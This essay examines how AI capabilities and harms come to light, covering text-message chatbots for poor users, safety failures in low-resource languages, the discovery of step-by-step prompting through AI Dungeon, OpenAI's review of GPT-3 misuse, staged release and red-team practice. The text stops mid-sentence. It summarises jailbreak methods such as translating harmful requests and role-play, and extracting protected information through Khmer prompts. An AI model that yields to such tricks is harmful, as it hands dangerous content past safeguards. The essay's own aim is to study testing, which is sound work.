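About 1.7 billion phones lack the internet connection that WhatsApp needs, according to the Center for Global Development's *SMS Charges May Be Inhibiting the Use of AI*. Their owners can still send text messages. Africell, a mobile operator in several African countries, sells a chatbot called AfriGPT that works by text message and needs only an old 2G network. People in Sierra Leone exchange more than 6,000 messages a day with it, according to the Oxford Internet Institute, whose researchers are studying its use.

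Unlimited messages cost 3 cents a day or 44 cents a month. In *Millions of People Are Using LLMs Who Have Never Googled Anything*, Levine, one of the Oxford researchers, describes customers who buy a single day's access every few months and use it heavily that day. Levine takes this as a sign that even these prices hold them back.

Africell can charge so little because it owns the network. An outside developer would typically pay an operator $5.33 to send 100 texts to phones without internet, about the price of a year of AfriGPT. The Center for Global Development estimates that text charges would make up 98% of the cost of each message even with GPT-5, a leading model in 2025. Some entrepreneurs have shelved plans for services such as farming advice and help for pregnant women. People with basic phones therefore mostly have to use whatever model their operator offers, if it offers one.

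AfriGPT users have to fit each question into one text of 160 characters. AfriGPT doesn't remember earlier messages, so they have to explain everything again to ask a follow-up. Levine expects many questions about farming, school and personal life, and almost none about software. Levine made these predictions before the analysis, so they don't yet show how the poorest users behave.

### How the request changes, and what a wrong answer costs

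Price and message limits encourage people to leave things out, so a model may receive a different request from the one the user had in mind. Someone who asks by text how much fertiliser to use may not have room to mention the crop, the soil and the size of the field. If the model asks about them, it won't remember the original question when the user replies.

Shared phones cause the opposite problem, because the model may receive too much context. In a survey at the end of the Sierra Leone study, 40% of teachers reported lending colleagues their phones to use the chatbot. WhatsApp has no button for starting a new conversation, so the researchers had to use another AI model to work out where one ended and the next began. If a mother asks about medicine for her baby's fever, and her brother then borrows the phone to ask how many tablets to take for a headache, a model that treats them as one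 person could easily give him the wrong dose.

Sharing may also discourage questions in the first place. In *Understanding Mobile Internet Use in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, a report for the mobile operators' association GSMA, Shanahan (2025) finds that shared and borrowed devices limit what people do online. Rural people and people who read poorly also do fewer things online, even if they use the internet daily. This fits LIRNEasia's finding that very poor phone users rarely looked for ways to save on calls.

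Many people who have trouble reading prefer to send voice notes. GiveDirectly found that voice features were slow and unreliable, and that the models were inconsistent in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language. If software transcribes or translates a word incorrectly, the model answers the wrong question. A user who can't read the transcript, or doesn't know the language of the translation, can't spot the error.

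Organisations that act as go-betweens change the request as well. The Sierra Leone chatbot sent each conversation to OpenAI's model with instructions to act as an education assistant, use short and simple language and assume the classroom had few resources. These instructions probably helped, but a developer who tests the model without them is not testing what the teacher uses. Go-betweens can also restrict the user. *Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs* (2026) reports that teachers in Cameroon found their chatbot's fixed menus restrictive, and that poor connections and data limits often interrupted them.

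A chatbot built for one purpose may have to handle an emergency outside it. *SIM-UT* (2026) tests health chatbots on WhatsApp by having programs play the users. In one scenario, a parent using a South African chatbot for hearing problems describes a child with symptoms of meningitis after an ear infection. The child could die if the chatbot responds only about hearing.

Chatbots may give these users wrong information no more often than other sources do. Björkegren and colleagues had 25 teachers from around the world rate answers to 100 of the Sierra Leonean questions without knowing where the answers came from. The teachers found inaccuracies in 10% of the AI's answers and 31% of the web results. The greater danger may be that nobody catches a chatbot's mistake before someone acts on it. People who search the web normally compare several pages, but the chatbot gives them one confident answer.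 A second opinion costs money, and a clinic may be hours away. Recipients in Rwanda often wrote late in the evening, when even a nearby office would be closed.

These conversations also contain more personal detail than a typical test question. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read 400 conversations that a program had labelled as expressing feelings or personal reflections. Nearly all 400 also contained a practical request. One person, for example, listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine did. In India, 69% of these expressive conversations were in English, compared with 89% of those in which people asked the chatbot to do a task. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella conclude that English-language safety tests that separate emotional support from practical help examine a case these users rarely present.

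Their criticism of such tests is persuasive, but their figures for expressive use are shaky. They estimate that it grew to about a fifth of conversations, but call this an upper bound because a human reader agreed with only 35% of the program's "expressive" labels. Trends can also depend on the method. The earlier draft reported that people were handing more tasks to ChatGPT, but the later version, which used a different model to label the conversations, found no such growth.

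### Safety in other languages

The best-known evidence that safeguards fail in some languages is a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach, summarised in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). They translated dangerous English requests into languages with little written text online. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but the translations got past its safeguards 79% of the time. A 2024 study by Deng and colleagues found that chatbots were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in such languages, even when the user wasn't trying to get any.

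A failure rate like 79% points to a population gap, since a handful of translated requests would have exposed the problem.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a small Llama model, which anyone can download, with 100 harmful requests in English and five other languages. Unsafe responses were far less common than in 2023. The paper reports a rate of 24% for one group of requests in Yoruba, a West African language, but that figure is based on six responses that a program marked as unsafe and no Yoruba speaker checked.

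Models are sometimes safer in another language than in English. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,235 pairs of harmful and harmless requests about topics such as terrorism and fraud. They wrote 496 of the pairs and took the rest from an older test called FORTRESS, and native speakers translated them all into Korean. The models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, generally gave less harmful material in Korean than in English. Many of the requests used tricks such as role-play. Without the tricks, closed models, which only their developers can modify, were still slightly safer in Korean, but models that anyone can download were safer in English.

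Korean has plenty of written text, so this gives limited reassurance to Yoruba speakers. But Lee and colleagues also cite a study in which some leading models gave more harmful answers in English than in languages with far less text. The study attributes part of the difference to weaker models being less capable in those languages. A model that writes poor Yoruba may seem safer simply because its answers are useless, including to people who need help.

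Developers may be able to repair the remaining failures. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examines the numbers a model computes as it processes a request. In languages with less text, these numbers still partly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction does not reliably lead to a refusal. The researchers reduced the failures by strengthening that link, without retraining the model.

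However, a failure has to be measured before anyone can fix it. *LSR* (2026) notes that organisations in Nigeria, Ghana and neighbouring countries use AI in health and law without safety tests in the languages their users speak. The tests that exist for other languages mostly count refusals. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that counting refusals misses cases where a model goes along with a user's dangerous assumption. For example, a father might write that his daughter feels better and he is saving the rest of her antibiotics for her brother. There is nothing to refuse, but the model needs to tell him, in a language he understands, that he is making a mistake.

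### Misuse and new abilities

Almost all the evidence from these users is about ordinary and often useful requests. In the studies of Rwanda, Sierra Leone and the four countries, people used chatbots' familiar abilities, such as explaining, translating and drafting, for purposes that a charity or a list of categories had not covered. None of the three studies reports an ability unknown to the model's developer, and none measures misuse.

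The absence of misuse from these studies is weak evidence that it is rare. The researchers were not looking for it, and the participants knew that other people might read their messages. A crowdworker who had used ChatGPT to cheat somebody would have had good reason not to sell that conversation to a university. But a lack of money is not evidence of bad intent, and nothing in these studies suggests that poor people misuse chatbots more than rich people do.

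The most detailed account of misuse by people under severe constraint comes from criminal compounds. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) draws on 145 interviews, conducted between 2022 and 2024, with insiders of romance-baiting scams, in which scammers win someone's affection online and then take their money. One insider it quotes is a Chinese trafficking victim from a compound in Sihanoukville, Cambodia. Another describes a boss who bought phone numbers and identity details in bulk, which workers used to open social media accounts and write to strangers. Insiders also mention AI translation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio).

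Trafficked workers are constrained users in the harshest sense, since somebody else decides what they type. The people who run the compound supply the plan and the money. Ingenuity in getting around a limit explains the missed calls and the films on Wikipedia, but it has little to do with how these workers use chatbots.

The scam needs only abilities that developers already know their models have, such as translation, and a message asking whether someone slept well is harmless by itself. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described systematic hand-offs within the operation, so one worker's requests might contain only a small part of the fraud. A red team that sent the same requests one at a time would probably see the model working as intended.

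## The view that only release shows what a model can do

Some people who build language models think testers will always miss something that the public will find. Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, told a conference that "you have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. Matuschak quotes Amodei's examples in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*. While OpenAI's staff were training GPT-3, they were surprised to find that it could speak Italian and write code in Python. They learned only after release, from a user's tweet, that it could also make websites in JavaScript.

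Supporters of this view can still think testing is useful, because the view requires only that a model can do more things than any team has time to try. GPT-3 is a good case to examine because there are records from both its users, who posted what they discovered, and OpenAI, which later reviewed the misuse it had dealt with.

### A character who could do sums

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, in a paper that reported failures on simple arithmetic such as multiplication. In June it began giving chosen developers and researchers access through an API, which let their programs send requests to the model on OpenAI's computers. One early customer was Latitude, a startup in Utah that made a text adventure game called AI Dungeon. A player typed what their character did or said, and the model wrote what happened next. OpenAI's marketing presented the game as an example of what its technology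 could do (Simonite, 2021, *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*).

In July some players asked the characters in their stories to do sums. On the anonymous message board 4chan, they shared conversations with Holo, a wise wolf from a Japanese cartoon. Players and early API users found that GPT-3 usually got a sum wrong when they simply asked for the answer, but could often get it right if a character worked through it step by step. Gwern, an independent writer on AI, describes both groups' findings in *NN Inner Monologue*, a history of the technique.

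Robertson (2020), in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, describes a more elaborate attempt inside the game. Robertson wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers, and first prompted it to explain how to do this. The explanations wandered, but some coaching produced a workable method. Robertson then ran two sessions side by side, one to take the first number off the list and the other to keep a running total. Given the list 9, 3, 4 and 5, they produced the correct total of 21. GPT-3 had trouble with larger numbers. For 455 plus 38, it failed to carry and gave 483, though its output claimed that it had remembered to carry.

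Robertson nearly gave up several times while looking for prompts that worked. Some readers tried similar things and got much poorer results. Another reader warned that people would be most impressed by demonstrations that hid how much of the work the human was doing, but thought Robertson's hid only a little.

OpenAI's paper had underestimated other abilities besides arithmetic. GPT-3 had done worse than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but Gwern reports that better prompts raised its score above 70%. For translation from French to English, a prompt with ten examples worked less well than one with none. Gwern's explanation is that researchers who test a model on scores of tasks can't spend long on the prompt for each, while a hobbyist can spend a week on one.

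### Why the steps help

A language model writes its reply in small pieces, each a word or part of a word, and does a fixed amount of calculation to choose each piece. If GPT-3 had to give the answer to 47 × 36 straight away, it had to fit the whole calculation into choosing the first few digits. A character who talked the sum through could do it in five easier steps:

- 47 × 30 = 1,410
- 40 × 6 = 240
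- 7 × 6 = 42
- 240 + 42 = 282
- 1,410 + 282 = 1,692

Before writing each line, the model reread the text, including the lines it had already written, so the conversation held its intermediate work.

Small improvements in each step make a correct answer much more likely. Suppose a problem takes five steps, a mistake in any of them ruins the result, and the model gets each step right with probability *p*. The chance of a correct answer is then *p* to the fifth power, which rises from 59% to 95% if breaking the problem into easier pieces raises *p* from 90% to 99%. Gwern guesses that getting the same improvement without better prompts might require a model more than ten times as large.

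The calculation also suggests why smaller models gained little from the technique. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will solve only about 8% of five-step problems, even if it writes out every step. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. Robertson did correct GPT-3 when it gave 5 as the answer to 0 plus 4, and it got the sum right on the next try.

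Although writing out steps helped GPT-3 so much, it didn't do so by default. Gwern suspects that this is because it had learned to imitate ordinary writing, in which people seldom show their working. An ordinary request therefore produced a guess, and GPT-3 did better only when someone set up a situation in which a person would explain each step.

### A way in for people on the waiting list

Most people who wanted to try GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 could not get access to OpenAI's API, which had a waiting list. But subscribers to the game AI Dungeon could play a GPT-3 version called Dragon, which cost about $5 a month according to a reader of Robertson's post. Derek Au, who wanted to ask GPT-3 about pottery, wrote that he was using the game while he waited for access, and one of its characters suggested that he sculpt a plate.

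Latitude knew that people were doing this and tried to make it harder. On 2 August the game's creator, Nick Walton, explained on Twitter (nickwalton00, 2020) that when a player started a game with their own prompt, the older and weaker GPT-2 wrote the first reply, to "prevent backdoor access to the OpenAI API". One user complained that they had bought the subscription specifically to get GPT-3. Another said they were seeing more demonstrations of GPT-3 made with the game than with the API itself.

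The game therefore gave access to people who could afford $5 but lacked permission to use the model directly. The free version ran on GPT-2, so anyone who couldn't pay had little chance of making the discovery. Similarly, LIRNEasia found that the very poorest phone users, many of whom had to borrow a handset, did little experimenting.

It is less clear that the constraint led to the discovery. Some API users, who had permission, also found that steps helped, and many of the 4chan players may just have been enjoying the game. I think the game's format probably mattered more than the waiting list, because players spent hours talking to fictional characters, and it is natural to ask a clever character to explain a sum.

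The game also gave a distorted picture of the model. The game used only about the last thousand tokens (pieces of text) of a story, and Latitude had trained its version further on adventure stories. According to Gwern, the researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis asked GPT-3 many questions through AI Dungeon and collected the ones it failed. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave GPT-3 those questions directly, it solved half of them.

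### Eighteen months to a famous paper

Players and API users found the technique within weeks of getting access, but researchers took much longer to publish it. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists the early posts, some dated 17 July 2020, alongside the later papers. Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* came out seven months after those posts, in February 2021, and Nye and colleagues' *Show Your Work* followed in November 2021. Wei and colleagues' *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which gave the technique its usual name, came out in January 2022. In May 2022, 22 months after the posts, Kojima and colleagues' *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners* showed that a general instruction to think step by step could be enough.

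People disagree about how much these papers owe to the players. Alex Reisner argued in The Atlantic in April 2026 that the AI industry was copying a trick that gamers on 4chan had invented. Gwern puts "rediscovered" in quotation marks when describing the academic work. Reynolds and McDonell knew what users had been sharing online.

But the idea is also obvious. Mathematics teachers ask pupils to show their working, and in 2017 Ling and colleagues published work on programs that learned to explain their solutions to algebra problems. Robertson called the idea "un-original" in 2020. Researchers may well have thought of it independently, and it would have spread once models were good enough to benefit from it, whoever had it first. The players have a strong claim to have been among the first to show that it worked with GPT-3, but a list of dates can't establish that the whole industry copied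 them without evidence of who read what.

If the idea was so obvious, a tester could have tried it before release. Finding it didn't require a million people, either. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reports that the game had more than a million players within six weeks of its 2019 launch, but only those with access to Dragon could have found the technique in GPT-3. Someone who knew what kind of conversation to set up could see the difference in a few attempts. The case is therefore mainly an example of the population gap. Release did reveal the ability, but a small group of patient people who liked odd conversations might have revealed it just as well.

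### The misuse OpenAI had not prepared for

Evidence about misuse supports the view better. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews nearly two years of access to GPT-3 and related models. Before release, the company had worried most about influence operations, in which a government or political group spreads misleading material while hiding its role. It had studied the malicious use of AI since 2018. It designed its rules and detection methods for risks such as misleading political writing and, for its programming model Codex, malicious software.

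OpenAI then stopped hundreds of people and groups who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some were advertising dubious medical products through spam, and others were using the model to act out racist fantasies. OpenAI admits that it was slower to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

OpenAI also changed its mind about one of its main precautions, a limit on the length of the text that GPT-3 could produce. It had set the limit because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. It then let a small number of customers generate longer text and found that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. It came to think that short posts might be the greater danger, because they can draw attention to misleading material that already exists. OpenAI had also limited how many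 requests a customer could send. This limit was meant to curb spam, but customers found that it also helped them control their spending.

Existing safety tests helped little with any of this. OpenAI found that academic question sets often measured one narrow problem, such as gender bias in job descriptions, or lumped many problems together as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers used the model to write. The prompts also differed in style from those customers sent. The company built its own programs to detect erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm.

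In April 2021 Latitude updated its game AI Dungeon to prevent sexual content involving children. According to Utah Business, many players turned against the company, and the game's rating in Google's app store fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6. Learning from what users did also put their privacy at risk. According to AI Dungeon's help pages, OpenAI shared stories from the game, without Latitude's knowledge or permission, with contractors who were labelling text to help it identify such content. One contractor posted parts of the stories on 4chan.

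A red team could easily have imagined spam for medical products. OpenAI says that it failed to anticipate some of the misuse, and that it anticipated other misuse but did not expect it to be so common. The second mistake is much harder to correct by testing, because how often people send spam through a model depends on what they can earn from it, what other methods cost and how likely they are to lose their accounts. A tester who shows that GPT-3 can write spam learns none of this. Before release, the best substitute for observing real use is probably to replay old conversations, but in June 2020 OpenAI had no earlier API to take them from.

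The review doesn't break down the hundreds of cases by type, so it doesn't show how common spam was compared with political propaganda. OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and professional influence operators are presumably better at hiding than people who sell fake cures. The company also had a commercial interest in concluding that it had learned things from release that it could not have learned from research. But its admission that its length limits had done little is easier to believe, because it doesn't flatter the company.

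### When the first harm is too much

But the same experience made Amodei worry, in the remarks that Matuschak quotes, that he could make a model that was very good at cyberattacks "and not even know that I've made that". If a million people have to use a model before anyone learns what it can do, one of them may find out how to attack a hospital with it.

Learning from release works when each mistake does fairly little harm and the developer can act on what it learns. Suppose an unforeseen misuse does harm *h* each time and happens *k* times before the developer notices and stops it. The total harm is then *k* × *h*. For spam, *h* is small, and a few hundred cases may be acceptable if they lead to rules that prevent many thousands more. But even one attack that kills large numbers of people is too many, however much the developer learns from it.

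The calculation gets worse if people can download the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run the model. OpenAI could quickly close a spammer's account or change its filters because every request to GPT-3 went through its own computers. A developer that has published its weights may notice the misuse but can't respond in either way, and *k* keeps rising for as long as anyone has a copy. OpenAI acknowledges that its lessons are most relevant to companies that offer their models through an API.

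Prompting techniques discovered after a model's release also work on copies people already have. Step-by-step prompting made GPT-3 better at arithmetic without any change to the model. If its weights had been public, anyone with a copy could have used the technique as soon as they heard of it. Better arithmetic would have been harmless, but the same could happen with a dangerous ability, so a developer who publishes weights has to consider what the best elicitation of the next several years might bring out, as well as what testers can bring out now.

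Publishing a model's weights helps testing because outside researchers can examine the model as closely as they like without anyone's permission. Their discoveries can also help developers of other models. But this benefit depends on the model's dangerous abilities being mild enough to discover in public, and nobody knows before release whether they are.

### Release in stages

Developers can reduce the risk by releasing a model to a few people first. OpenAI did this with GPT-3. It started with a private test, tried new uses with small groups of customers, and ended the waiting list only when it was more confident that it could detect misuse.

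Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with a model it considered more dangerous. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack into software. The organisations were to use it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much more useful for finding them.

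On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The public therefore got most of the new model's abilities about two months after the first organisations did, though the safeguards held back some of the riskier ones.

Staged release is a sensible answer to the objection about grave harm, but it works only if the developer already has some idea of the danger. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because it knew about the model's hacking ability. A developer that didn't suspect a dangerous ability would have no reason to be so careful. Staged release therefore can't replace testing, because it relies on testing to find the main dangers.

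The choice of early users also determines what a developer learns. The organisations in Project Glasswing had software to protect, so they were well placed to find out what Mythos Preview could do with software. They had no particular reason to ask it about a child's cough or a crooked sleeve, and the programme gave no access to someone with a borrowed phone. But Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, and ordinary users would have contributed little to that.

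The first stage of GPT-3's release reached more people than the developers and researchers OpenAI had chosen. One of those developers ran the game AI Dungeon, whose customers included people OpenAI had left on the waiting list. Some of the most interesting early discoveries came from these users. A stricter first stage would have prevented some of the misuse in AI Dungeon, but it would probably also have prevented users from getting the character Holo to do sums.

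A developer that wanted to learn about unplanned uses could add a stage of testing by ordinary people before release. M-PESA's pilot is a useful precedent. It gave fewer than 500 borrowers a phone and let them do as they liked with it for about 17 months. An AI company could block a new model's most dangerous abilities and give free access to a few hundred people with slow connections or little money. Two months would be enough to discover common uses, though perhaps not the ones that depend on neighbours teaching each other.

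Blocking requests also limits what release can show about a model. When Fable 5's safeguards send a request to a weaker model, the reply shows what the weaker model can do, and nobody learns what the stronger one would have done, however many people ask. The safeguard is meant to do this, but as a result only a small number of vetted users and anyone who finds a way around it can discover the most dangerous uses.

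### What has changed since 2020

The leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer, without a special prompt. According to Gwern, developers were routinely training models on examples of step-by-step reasoning by 2023. Written reasoning still matters a great deal to the models' performance. Woodruff and colleagues (2026), listed in the *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, estimated that without it, leading models succeed about half the time on problems that take three minutes.

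Sprague and colleagues found in a 2024 paper, also in the directory, that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. Liu and colleagues, in another paper listed there, found that it can make models worse at tasks where thinking makes people worse. A tester who always lets a model reason at length could therefore underestimate it on some tasks, just as OpenAI's researchers underestimated GPT-3 by asking for the answer at once.

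Testers also can't find out what a model can do just by reading its reasoning. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that reasoning makes models more accurate, but that the text they write isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside them.

Testers also put more effort into elicitation than they did in 2020. The UK's AI Security Institute has a written protocol for it, and ARC Prize tests the same model with more than one setup. The setup can still affect scores greatly. GPT-6 Astra's two best scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles were 37 percentage points apart.

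AI Dungeon's players had come across a similar problem with GPT-3, which did badly at sums because it wrote no working. The later models did badly at puzzles partly because the test software threw their working away, but this time OpenAI's own researchers found the problem.

Developers have a good reason to look for ways to raise a model's score on a famous benchmark, because a higher score is good publicity. They have less to gain from discovering that the model is better at writing malicious software than their tests suggested, because the discovery could delay a release. Companies may therefore become very good at eliciting the abilities they want to advertise, while testing less thoroughly for the ones they would prefer not to find.

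ARC Prize's figures compare two setups that experts chose, so they don't measure how much the public would add. To measure that, a developer could publish the best score its testers reached before release on a set of tasks, then keep the same model available and record the best score anyone reached on those tasks over the following year.

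## The view that red teams are made up of the wrong people

The people who got GPT-3 to do sums in AI Dungeon were players. If testers miss things because they differ from people like these, developers should recruit different testers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual complaints about in-house red teams: their members are too alike, they know too much about the system, and they look for the kinds of harm the developer has defined instead of those users would name.

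Hiring more varied testers would address only part of the problem. If they work through the developer's checklist, they may still find only what is on it, so the claim has to cover how companies organise testers as well as who they are.

### How developers recruit and brief testers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full account of an early Anthropic exercise in which 324 people in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get the company's models to misbehave. Nearly all the testers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small online jobs, and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. Only 115 answered a survey about themselves. Of those, about four-fifths were white, and two-thirds had a degree, twice the national share.

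The testers received instructions to "make the AI behave badly" and a few suggested topics, but otherwise chose their own approach. At each turn the model gave two replies, and the tester picked the more harmful one. At the end the tester rated the attempt from 0 to 4.

About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. Some of them used a template, asking for an insult for one group after another, which makes sense when people are paid by the conversation. The models had learned some Python in training, yet none of the attacks tried to get harmful code out of them. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found successful kinds of attack that don't appear in the dataset, including one in which the model plays a malicious character.

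The missing code attacks support the view that testers' backgrounds limit what they find, since a team of programmers would surely have tried some. But insiders found the other missing attacks, the opposite of what critics of in-house teams would predict. The staff presumably knew the models much better than someone paid per conversation. Ganguli and colleagues could not check whether a tester's background affected the attacks because Anthropic collected the data anonymously.

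Red-teaming practice now varies widely. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, of which 38 used human testers and 190 were automated. The testers ranged from members of the public to licensed professionals. They typically had between thirty minutes and two weeks, and worked for wages, prizes or because the organisers appealed to their wish to make AI safer. Some reports mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

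Many testers still work mainly with people like themselves. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 testers, none of whom reported red teaming with an expert from outside computer science. Microsoft's team, by contrast, started in 2018 with a focus on security, but Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how it now asks specialists to judge answers about medicine or weapons that neither the team nor another model can assess. Psychologists, sociologists and doctors are also helping it write guidelines for testing how chatbots treat people in distress.

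Bullwinkel and colleagues also give a good reason to involve ordinary people. They think harmful content is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when an attacker extracts the same content on purpose, yet most researchers assume an attacker. They leave open how to bring in people from other backgrounds, and ask whether public projects could do it.

The wording of the instructions can change the results even if the tester stays the same. Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real red-teaming exercises with human testers, including Anthropic's, and rewrote them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, making 22,500 attempts. Very general and very specific instructions led to more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with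 examples also tended to do better, while those with definitions of harm did worse.

People may not respond to instructions as a program does. But the experiment gives a reason not to compare two red teams that had different briefings, because the briefings alone could cause a difference in what they found.

### Testing as the last step

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, studied what happens to testers inside organisations. They interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with testers, including company staff, outside contractors and university researchers. The interviewees' average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had been doing the work for less than a year.

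Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, fixing a basic flaw is expensive and may delay the launch. On the fifth day of an exercise, one contractor's boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win because it would save trouble later. Another team got into a weather-forecasting system and paused its sensors. Its leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop.

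These testers had found serious problems. If a company ignores a finding and a user later runs into the same flaw, outsiders will probably assume that the testers missed it. Recruiting different testers would not help, because the company could ignore them too.

Other habits kept testers from looking for some problems. At a large social media company, four people each checked an AI commenting tool against a share of a keyword list, and their discussions did not go beyond the list. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms. An engineer at a shopping site said regulators were unlikely to single out her company as long as it was the second-worst at following the rules.

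Testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to attack it where they expected it to be weak, which made them predictable. One manager told testers to avoid any method already described online, assuming the engineers would have blocked it, so possibly nobody checked whether they had.

Few of the testers used any research on users. When Ren and colleagues asked the testers whom they were protecting, they gave vague answers, such as teenagers or people who easily believe others. One company did recruit real users, but it chose unusually aggressive ones to act as attackers.

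Some risks to vulnerable people stayed hidden until release because they depend on what a person does after reading the answer. One tester's team surveyed users and found that elderly people who received a single false warning from an AI weather service were unlikely to trust it again. A false warning looks like an ordinary mistake to a tester reading the output, but it can lead the user to ignore the next warning, which may be true.

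Experts did not always make up for the lack of users. A company building a therapy chatbot brought in psychologists, who supplied standard questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but people often found them confusing or annoying when they came from an AI, and the team had to shorten them.

A team testing an app for trying on clothes and make-up considered people with poor connections and ran it on a weak network. The early results fell short of Apple's app store requirements, so the company had to take them seriously. This outside standard gave the team influence that many of the other testers lacked.

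Seventeen interviews in one country can't show how common these habits are, and nobody counted the problems that the teams missed. Keyword lists may also matter more in China, where the government regulates what chatbots write. But teams in other countries also face pressure to launch on time.

### Exercises that recruited other people

In November 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models. Most were experts on language, society or culture. IMDA told them to write like ordinary users and avoid hacking tricks, according to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). In half a day they produced 1,335 examples that annotators accepted as harmful, 86% of them with a single prompt. Questions about flattering traits, such as which South Korean province has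 the prettiest people, worked especially well.

The organisers started with a well-known American test that has nine categories of bias. Caste is not among them, but the Indian participants ranked it as their greatest concern. In the age category, the Vietnamese participants worried about prejudice against the young rather than the old, because people in Vietnam tend to show older people more respect.

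A follow-up online exercise drew 308 people from seven countries. Annotators accepted 61% of the answers these participants flagged, compared with 60% of those the experts flagged. Cultural expertise may therefore have done little to help people recognise a biased answer, although IMDA warns that annotators found the judgement hard and applied it differently from country to country.

No team of AI specialists did the same task, so the exercise cannot show that specialists would have missed these biases. A specialist in California might not think to test for caste bias, but could probably find biased answers within minutes once someone suggested it. If so, developers might get much of the benefit by asking local people what to look for and having their existing testers search for it.

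Local people sometimes make the search for flaws more effective. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a later event at which more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract protected information from apps. In English, one participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to get the information from an app that revealed it immediately in response to a simple question in Khmer. This was one person's experience with one app, but a team that spoke only English would not have discovered the difference.

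American organisers recruited even more widely. In late 2024 any adult living in the United States could enrol in an exercise linked to the standards agency NIST, and 457 people did. But the tasks were narrow. Participants had to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make mistakes and a film guide to reveal spoilers. The organisers then chose testers for a second event from the 30 highest scorers, which favours people who are good at this sort of contest. Kennedy and colleagues describe both events but report no comparison with an in-house team.

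Public events also come late in development. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and attended three such events. They found that organisers invite the public only to evaluate systems that companies have already built. A participant who thinks the product is a bad idea has little chance to say so.

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a proper comparison. The researchers worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab, choosing towns away from the capitals and biggest cities. Over twelve weeks, 524 people submitted about 26,000 examples of harmful pictures from image generators. The researchers compared these with the results of Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier online contest in which 104 people had used a similar interface.

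The prompts from the four regions were more varied in culture and language, and the testers found harms that did not fit existing categories. For example, some Nigerian participants flagged a picture of a cat's eye because people there associate cats with witchcraft. A tester who didn't know this could have seen nothing wrong with the same picture. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites a related finding that people from a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than other people did.

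But the two groups differed in more than where they lived. The 524 participants had workshops, brainstorming sessions and regular feedback, and the researchers encouraged them to draw on their own surroundings and write longer prompts. Some of the extra variety may come from this coaching. The participants were also mostly university students, so their results are a poor guide to what people with very little money or schooling would find.

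### Estimating what two teams both missed

All these exercises turned up new examples, but a second team just like the first would have too. The overlap between two teams' findings gives an estimate of how much they have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

Suppose one team finds 40 problems, another team working separately finds 30, and 12 problems are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it was equally likely to find any problem, its own 30 findings should be about 30% of all the problems there are, which makes the total 100. In general:

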